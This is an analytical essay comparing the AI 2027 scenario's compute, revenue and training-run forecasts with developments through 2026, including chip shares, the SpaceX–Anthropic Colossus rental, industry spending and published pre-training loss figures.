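AI 2027 gives DeepCent half as much compute as OpenBrain in 2027, after the Chinese government has pooled the country's chips. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned slightly more than a million H100-equivalents, while OpenAI alone used 1.7 million, so pooling would have given China about 60 per cent as much compute as OpenAI. Without pooling, the gap is much larger. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that leading Chinese developers other than ByteDance have 100 to 200 megawatts at most, compared with the 5 gigawatts he expects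 Anthropic to have by the end of 2026.

China's share looks much larger when measured by electricity than by processing power. The forecast for *Europe 2031* uses the same Epoch AI data for both measures and puts the share at 11.5 per cent in gigawatts but about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents. These figures imply that China's chips need about 2.5 times as much electricity as everyone else's for the same processing power. H100-equivalents are the better guide to how much AI a country can train. Comparing the 11.5 per cent with Dean's forecast of 12 per cent for China would make his forecast look accurate when it was probably too high.

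Even the 5 per cent figure may overstate China's share. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of the country's AI compute, and Epoch AI warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect how they perform in practice.

### How xAI came to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic

xAI was supposed to be one of the fastest growers in Dean's forecast. He expected it to add 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, but by Epoch AI's estimates it added about 400,000. Then, in May 2026, it rented its first large data centre to a competitor.

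The data centre is Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI switched on the first 100,000 chips there in September 2024 and eventually installed about 230,000, equivalent to 276,000 H100s. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. By May, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) had quoted Musk explaining that training had already moved to a newer site, Colossus 2.

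The company also had trouble using the chips it had. The Miami Herald reported an internal memo that put the utilisation of xAI's chips at 11 per cent. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX told investors that the deal would let it "monetize unused compute capacity" (quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*). Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly to run its AI for subscribers.

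By June the deal had grown to about 325,000 chips across both Colossus sites, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. In October, Anthropic disclosed that it had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion in total, and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compares the two sets of terms in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. Google also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX, starting in October, for $920 million a month. By late November, SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

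A deal like this changes the difference between two developers by twice the compute transferred, because one loses the chips that the other gains. In mid-2026, SpaceX's two sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic had roughly the same amount from other suppliers, counting only its total at the end of 2025 and the later growth of the Indiana campus. Colossus 1 alone raised Anthropic's total to about 1.7 million and left SpaceXAI with 1.1 million, so Anthropic had about 1.5 times as much compute as SpaceXAI.

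A forecast that treats each rival's chips as fixed would miss this kind of transfer. Dean assumed that xAI would keep using all the chips it owned, but his broader prediction that compute would move towards the strongest developers fits the case well. The chips went to Anthropic even though it had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Renting chips lets any developer with enough money catch up without spending years building its own data centres.

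Rented chips are also easier to lose. Musk said that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, and Willison noted that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Under the contracts' October terms, either side can also cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that SpaceX could have the first of the chips back by early April 2027. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models.

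## Whether revenue and investment can sustain the growth

AI 2027's compute forecast depends on a financial loop in which better models bring in more revenue, the revenue attracts capital, and the capital pays for the chips that train still better models. Dean forecasts the leading company's income and spending, starting from OpenAI's figures up to 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
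| Leading company's revenue | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Leading company's compute cost | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |
| World spending on AI data centres | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |

A dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, so the company can increase its compute 3.4-fold a year by increasing its spending about 2.4-fold. Its revenue grows slightly more than threefold a year and exceeds its compute spending in 2026. By 2027 the company has $40 billion left after paying for compute, though it must still pay for staff, data and marketing.

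The company doesn't have to raise all the capital itself. Dean expects it to spend about $90 billion on its own data centres by the end of 2027 and to rent the rest of its compute from cloud companies, which pay for their own buildings and chips.

In the scenario itself, Kokotajlo and colleagues are more cautious about OpenBrain's 2026 revenue. They put it at $35 billion instead of $45 billion, which doesn't cover the company's $40 billion compute bill. They also put "global AI capex" at $1 trillion, but this is the cost of all the AI compute in use, so it isn't directly comparable to Dean's $600 billion, which is one year's spending.

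### The case for $100 billion by mid-2027

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, co-wrote parts of AI 2027 and worked out where so much revenue could come from. Its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* begins with the record time for a company to reach $100 billion in annual revenue, which has been falling by about 40 per cent a decade. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years would be the fastest rise ever, but it would fit that trend.

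In the projection, OpenAI's annual revenue from consumer subscriptions grows from $3.8 billion in early 2025 to $14.5 billion in June 2027, and its revenue from assistants for office workers grows from $2.3 billion to $17.4 billion. Revenue from agents, which do whole tasks or jobs with little supervision, grows from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion, about two-thirds of the total. FutureSearch thought OpenAI could reach $100 billion in time only by building a huge new business in agents.

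This describes what would have to happen for the scenario to be affordable and is not a forecast. In May 2025, FutureSearch (2025) forecast that OpenAI's revenue would be $39 billion a year in mid-2027, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between $11 billion and $70 billion. In an interview published as Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, FutureSearch called even OpenAI's own target of $125 billion by 2029 highly implausible. Dean also warns that his financial figures depend on AI improving as fast as it does in the scenario.

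### Early objections

Some readers pointed out that Dean based his revenue trend on two data points, OpenAI's $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024. Two points can't show whether growth is steady or about to slow. Dean assumed growth would slow only gradually, from fourfold in 2024 to threefold in 2027.

Others doubted that investors would pay for a training run a hundred times larger than the biggest of 2024, especially after the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025. They assumed a price of around $100 billion, which is about right for the chips, but the run itself would cost much less. Dean puts OpenAI's largest run of 2024 at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy 4.8 million H100-equivalents for six months, and at Dean's 2026 price of $20,000 each, the chips would cost about $95 billion. If they last four years, the run uses an eighth of their life,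 worth about $12 billion. The company can use the chips for the rest of that time to serve customers and run experiments. Investors therefore have to believe that the whole business, rather than one model, can justify spending $100 billion.

More hostile critics read AI 2027 as a pitch for OpenAI's investors. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 and needed to keep raising money. More spending made sense only if future models would earn vastly more than current ones, and in AI 2027 they do, with hardly any American competition. The critic who made the charge in most detail thought the authors meant well but were too steeped in OpenAI's worldview to see past it. The charge is a reason to check the numbers, though it can't show that they are wrong. It is stronger as a complaint that the scenario gives the leading company so few American rivals.

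*Comments on "AI 2027"*, a critique posted online, makes the fullest financial case against the forecast. It starts with OpenAI's research spending of about $4 billion in 2024 and multiplies it by 2.6 a year, which gives $70 billion in 2027 and $183 billion in 2028. By comparison, worldwide venture capital investment in enterprise software was $155 billion in 2024. Unlike most software companies, OpenAI also pays heavily to serve each customer, and it owed Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue. The critique argues that investors ultimately want a profit, which OpenAI couldn't make, so it couldn't keep raising exponentially more money. It concludes that if the AI forecast for 2027 narrowly missed that date, it might not arrive until the mid-2030s, because the funding would collapse first.

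Lifland replied that he was very sceptical of such a steep drop. If AI were close to automating research in 2027, he expected revenue to be rising and investment to continue, perhaps at a slower rate. Another commenter noted that if every company had to cut its research budget, none would fall behind a competitor that hadn't.

The critique also says that controlling $400 billion of data centres would require the largest financial transaction in history. This overstates the problem, because in Dean's forecast several cloud companies own most of those data centres. But the critique makes a good point that FutureSearch seemed to assume OpenAI would have a near-monopoly on agents, although the company had no great technical advantage and business customers behave differently from consumers.

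### Revenue through 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $20 billion in 2025, up from about $6 billion the year before. The AI Futures Project had predicted $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the AI 2027 scenario.

OpenAI's revenue grew more slowly in early 2026, then sped up sharply. Sacra's *OpenAI* gives revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and an annualised $40 billion in July. By the autumn, FutureSearch put the annualised figure near $50 billion, and in a separate forecast it expects $63–68 billion at the end of the year. On these figures, OpenAI would earn roughly $37 billion in 2026, just above the scenario's $35 billion and well below Dean's $45 billion.

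FutureSearch then expects growth of 20 to 25 per cent a quarter through the first half of 2027, which would take OpenAI's revenue to between $91 billion and $106 billion a year by the middle of 2027. FutureSearch's central forecast for that date was once $39 billion, and it had described $100 billion as a special case. In late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at revenue of $100 billion by 2027, according to Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*.

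Anthropic grew even faster. Epoch AI reports that its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Dean had expected the leading company to reach $50 billion at the end of 2026. Even if Anthropic's sales had stopped growing in May, its revenue for the year would be about $37 billion.

The critics were too pessimistic about how much money AI could earn, but right that no single company would earn nearly all of it. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue after starting the year with much less compute. Dean had reasoned that Anthropic would have fewer chips because its lower revenue gave it less access to capital. In 2026 the link between revenue and compute worked in Anthropic's favour, as coding agents brought in revenue that it could use to rent more compute. Using revenue to get more compute can help a challenger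 with a better product catch up, as well as help the leader stay ahead.

The two companies also differ in how much they depend on investors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, a quarter more than Dean forecast and well above its likely revenue. Anthropic's compute spending reportedly doubled from $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, but its second-quarter revenue was probably about $10 billion, more than enough to cover that spending.

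OpenAI has found investors so far. Sacra puts its total funding at $178 billion, more than the $155 billion that the critique cited to show how little venture capital was available. Going public has been harder. PitchBook (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI's advisers offered management a choice between listing that year at a valuation below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to seek the full $1 trillion. In September, Altman said it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public. FutureSearch's central estimate for the listing is October 2027. By then in the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's AI is already doing nearly all of the company's research.

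### Spending by the whole industry

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that world spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, far above the $600 billion Dean forecast for 2026. Epoch's figure is almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

Investors have accepted much higher spending than Dean expected for a broadly similar supply of compute. If chip sales in 2026 come to about 30 million H100-equivalents, as recent growth suggests, $1 trillion of spending is about $33,000 per H100-equivalent, while Dean's figures for the year imply $24,000. The comparison is rough because some of the money pays for buildings that will hold later chips, but higher memory prices have also raised costs.

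This is good evidence that capital was available through 2026. Epoch AI concluded in an August study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier developers' compute. But the largest cloud companies were already spending most of their operating profits on compute, so further rapid growth depends increasingly on borrowing or new revenue.

Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 0.9 per cent of the world's economic output in 2026 to 1.3 per cent in 2027 and 1.4 per cent in 2028. With economic growth and chips that offer about 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year, that investment would buy roughly twice as much new compute in 2027 as in 2026, enough for Dean's 100 million H100-equivalents. In 2028 it would buy only about 1.5 times as much as in 2027.

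The investment still needs to pay off. Since 2023, the investor David Cahn has been estimating the revenue needed to justify spending on AI data centres. Cahn (2026), *AI's $1.5T Question*, puts it at $1.5 trillion, up from $840 billion a year earlier. By the middle of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $85 billion a year. Other companies earn money from AI too, and data centres last for several years, but investors are paying for revenue that doesn't exist yet. If they lose patience, OpenAI would be more exposed than Google, which can fund AI from its other businesses.

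### When the leaders run out of room

Even with willing investors, the leading companies' compute can't grow faster than the world's indefinitely, because their share can't exceed 100 per cent. In You's example for Epoch AI, two companies together use 20 per cent of the world's compute. Their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, so their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent in five.

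In Dean's forecast, the leading developers run out of share to gain sooner. If his five American developers kept gaining share at the same rate after 2027, they would have about 95 per cent of the world's compute by the end of 2028. They would probably stop gaining share before then, since Google and Meta need chips for search and advertising, and many other companies use AI. After that, the five developers' combined compute could grow no faster than the industry's, and one developer could outgrow the rest only by taking share from them.

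Faster growth for the whole group would then require much faster growth in world spending. To keep the leaders' compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to install about four times as much new compute each year as the year before. If chips offer 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year, annual spending has to roughly triple (4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1). Epoch AI says only that it would have to more than double. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, threefold growth would mean spending $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029, the latter being about 8 per cent of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

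Even if growth slowed, the leaders would still have more compute each year. If the world added only as many chips in 2028 as Dean forecasts for 2027, its total compute would still grow 1.6-fold, before subtracting chips that wear out. OpenAI's plans already point to somewhat slower growth. Its data centre capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year between 2025 and 2027.

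### What slower compute growth would delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to complete software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

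Their model has two equations:

- Y = F(A × C)
- dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute used for research experiments, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of training compute. In the first equation, more training compute or better algorithms lengthen the time horizon. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

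Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments take constant shares of research compute. Since compute and time horizon have both grown exponentially, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the time horizon's. A slowdown in compute growth slows progress in two ways, by leaving less compute for training models and less for finding better ways to train them.

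They tested part of this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Over a range of about four orders of magnitude in training compute, models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families well, though the gains seemed to shrink slightly for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families.

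The estimates of future compute come from OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025, in which growth stays near the historical trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. It would reach an 80 per cent success rate on them seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If the gains from compute are shrinking, the delays would be longer still, and even week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

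The projections predate the revenue growth of 2026, so OpenAI may now be able to afford more compute than it then planned. The slowdown in compute growth would also begin after the events of AI 2027, so it matters to the scenario mainly if progress is late. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates that progress is running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The three forecasters disagree about when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median is November 2027, Halstead's is January 2029 and Lifland's is January 2030. The slowdown would begin after Kokotajlo's date but before Lifland's, so on Lifland's forecast the leaders would have to reach this point with compute growing more slowly.

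The main objection to Whitfill and colleagues is that AI could do the research itself. They acknowledge that their model rules out a runaway acceleration from software alone, because it assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute and not on the supply of researchers. An appendix adds human researchers to the model, whose number grows 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI. In that version, halving the growth rate of compute slows progress by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

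The result changes a great deal if AI systems can substitute for those researchers. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year but the supply of research labour grew tenfold a year, time horizons would lengthen slightly faster than before the slowdown, based on the appendix's estimates. Automated research could therefore make up for scarcer capital, provided that these systems can make progress without a matching increase in compute for their experiments.

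## From a company's chips to its largest training run

Money and chips determine how much compute a company has, but its managers still decide how much of it to put into a single model. Dean estimates the size of each of OpenBrain's training runs by multiplying six quantities:

- Training compute = world's chips × company's share × fraction used for training × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

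OpenBrain trains Agent-1 from July 2025 to February 2026. Dean multiplies a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by OpenBrain's 9 per cent share and a training fraction of 40 per cent, which gives 648,000 H100-equivalents. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and utilisation is the fraction of full speed that they achieve in practice. At 30 per cent utilisation, each H100-equivalent performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Over eight months, or about 2.1 × 10⁷ seconds, they perform a total of 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Dean rounds to 4 × 10²⁷.

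The table applies the same calculation to all five models, counting the first and last months in full.

| Model | Training period | World's chips | Share | Used for training | H100-equivalents in training | Formula gives (FLOP) | Dean's figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024–May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 40% | 240,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025–Feb 2026 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 650,000 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
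| Agent-2 | Apr 2026–Mar 2027 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 1.9M | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | Mar–Aug 2027 | 60M | 16% | 24% | 2.3M | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | adds 10²⁸ |
| Agent-4 | Aug–Dec 2027 | 80M | 18% | 20% | 2.9M | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | adds 10²⁸ |

Dean isn't consistent about utilisation. He uses 30 per cent for OpenBrain's yearly budget, 40 per cent elsewhere, and, in a footnote, 35 per cent for pre-training and 20 per cent for post-training. Using 40 per cent for Agent-1 would not change its training compute much, bringing it to 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

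More importantly, the formula assigns all of the company's training compute to one model. Dean's own account of 2024 suggests a smaller share. He estimates that OpenAI could perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that year and used 40 per cent of it, or 10²⁷, for training. Its largest pre-training run took about 3 × 10²⁶ (100,000 H100s for four months), and the reinforcement learning he describes would add roughly 1.3 × 10²⁶. Together, these are less than half of the training compute. With the same share, Agent-1's training run would have used less than 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

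### How OpenBrain divides its compute

Dean also forecasts how the leading company will use the rest of its chips. These uses include generating synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training other models, and monitoring, which is using AI to check what other AI systems write and do.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute, in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1M | 4M | 7M | 15M |
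| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Training's share of the company's chips halves, but the number used for training still rises, from 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 3 million in late 2027. The number used for experiments grows much faster, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to more than 5 million. Dean expects this shift because once AI systems do the research, the company has plenty of researchers but too few chips to test their ideas, and this shortage limits the pace of research.

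In 2027, OpenBrain keeps post-training the large model it built in 2026 and does no large pre-training run. Dean adds that security worries would make the company reluctant to copy the model to more data centres. He expects the models OpenBrain uses for research to shrink from about 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 2 trillion by the end of 2027, while becoming far more capable than any human. The forecast of rapidly growing runs therefore covers only late 2024 to March 2027, and most of that period has now passed.

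### How the authors graded their predictions for 2025

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. They grouped the predictions by category, combined the results, and concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By July, a preliminary analysis with more data had raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

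The overall score depends on how they combine the predictions. When they gave every prediction equal weight instead of grouping them, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84, though they think this is a worse guide. The individual results also vary widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 per cent to 85 by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5. AI's time horizon on coding tasks, at 80 per cent reliability, grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the team's model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph that the team had published with an error in it.

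Lifland and Kokotajlo judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. They stressed that they were extremely uncertain because companies no longer disclose training compute.

Dean's schedule had Agent-0 finishing training at 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2025 and Agent-1 finishing at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the month the grades came out. If GPT-4.5 was the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run that Dean attributed to OpenAI in 2024, the best guess implies that the compute forecast for Agent-1 was about thirteen times too high.

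### Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

More direct evidence came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic said that many of these models used considerably less and clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN's LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

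A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use a fortieth of the compute that AI 2027 gives for Agent-1 and a tenth of its figure for Agent-0. That is only five times its figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could complete such a run in a little over three days at 30 per cent utilisation.

"Most" allows for exceptions, which could be the most important models. Anthropic's 2026 releases include small models such as Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Fable 5.2, its most capable public model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with larger runs for the Mythos and Fable models and probably for Opus 5.5. He guesses that the models under the limit include several earlier versions of Opus. To interpret the disclosure, he supposes that Fable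 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would still be less than a tenth of Agent-1's training compute, four months after OpenBrain was due to finish Agent-1.

Todd had suggested earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the sudden improvement in Mythos. Kaplan's statement doesn't rule this out, since Mythos may be one of the exceptions, but it does mean that at least some models advanced the frontier without a large run.

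The statement also covers only Anthropic's released models, not its strongest internal ones. Anthropic had a reason to choose 10²⁶ FLOP whatever the true figures were, because it is a legal threshold in California and New York. The models' actual training compute could be anywhere below that.

### What falling loss adds

OpenAI hasn't published the FLOP used for its recent models, but in November it published a measure of what its pre-training achieved, called the loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), and a lower loss means better predictions (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the loss as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. He acknowledged that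 publishing it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on computer code from its own projects. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scores 0.761. These losses mean that GPT-4 assigned the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 40 per cent, and Astra assigns it 47 per cent.

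In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's losses. The table combines both companies' figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks into a single measure of model capability. The numbers come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses are comparable only within a company.

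| Model | Company | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
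| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The pre-training losses of OpenAI's models support the AI Futures Project's guess about run sizes through the end of 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pre-training hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had trained a much bigger model than GPT-4.5 and released it in 2025, that model should also have had a lower loss. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.5 later reached about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

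Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Bigger runs, better methods or better data could have caused this. Raschka wished that OpenAI had plotted loss against training FLOP, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Without that chart, it is unclear whether OpenAI began catching up with Dean's forecast in 2026 or found ways to reach a lower loss with runs of the same size.

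Anthropic's figures suggest that its models, at least, improved mainly through better methods. Their loss fell sharply between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the models of 2026, although most of the 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Opus 5.5 also has a lower loss than Fable 5, which came out three months earlier and belongs to a line of larger models. Nesov takes this as a sign that Anthropic had found new pre-training methods, which he thinks had about the same effect as tripling compute.

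The sudden change in OpenAI's curve could be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The figures also may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change in the curve, but he agrees that it could.

### Why runs stayed smaller than forecast

Reinforcement learning gave companies a way to improve their models with less compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o with extra training that used less than a tenth of the original pre-training compute. The same amount of additional pre-training would have barely changed the score. Some of o1's gain came from letting it think for longer before answering, but a comparison of GPT-4.5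 and o3 also suggests that reinforcement learning was the more efficient use of compute. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pre-training, yet o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability scale. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own version of the scale had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Reinforcement learning used so little compute because it started from almost nothing, and this can't last. If it uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase makes the two stages equal and nearly doubles the whole run. Another tenfold increase makes the run more than five times larger again. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months. That growth must have slowed a lot for the Claude models under 10²⁶ FLOP.

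Better methods and data also let companies get more from each run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates these gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in November 2026 would match one of about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP using the methods of February 2025. This doesn't make Dean's figures for the runs themselves more accurate, because AI 2027 counts algorithmic progress separately, on top of the extra compute. But it helps explain how capabilities could advance at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace with much smaller runs. AI 2027 attributed about half of AI progress to algorithms, while *My picture of the present in AI* suggests perhaps 60 to 80 per cent.

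Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that the sixfold figure is only a rough guide. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times, or less than twofold a year. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

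Patel and Han's estimate is probably too low for large models. Their biggest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than 10²⁶, and many improvements work better at larger scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which one design saves 10 per cent in a small run and makes a large one four times as efficient. If many methods behave like this, a company that keeps its runs small also misses some of the benefit of its own research.

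Larger models take more computing to use as well as to train. Dean expected Agent-2, with a thousand times GPT-4's training compute, to use about 10 trillion parameters for each token it produces. That is fifty times his estimate for GPT-4o, so each token would take roughly fifty times as much computing. A company already short of chips could serve far fewer customers with such a model. Many developers therefore train a large model and use its outputs to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

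Distillation also makes the smaller model's training compute look lower than it was. Epoch AI says the usual counts leave out the compute used to train the larger model and to generate its outputs. They often also omit the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is a fifth of all compute in Dean's budget for 2024 to 2026. A Claude model trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP could have gained part of its ability from a larger model whose compute isn't included in that total.

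The companies had large enough data centres. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024. Starting from 100,000 H100s, that trend reaches about a million H100-equivalents after two years, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in four months. By the autumn of 2026, a developer could have trained something close to Agent-1 at one site if it had taken the chips from other work.

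Anthropic also needed its chips for work other than large training runs. At the end of 2025 they could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1 per cent of that capacity, and ten would take about a tenth. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Serving customers also takes a large amount, and was the main reason Anthropic rented Colossus 1.

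### Total compute without giant runs

Dean's forecast of total compute doesn't depend on the size of any particular run, and it was right. He expected the leading company to have an average of a million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI at the start and end of the year average almost exactly that. But he was probably wrong about how OpenAI would use its chips. By his figures, OpenAI's largest run took about 12 per cent of its compute in 2024. If it trained nothing substantially larger in 2025, its largest run that year took only about 3 per cent.

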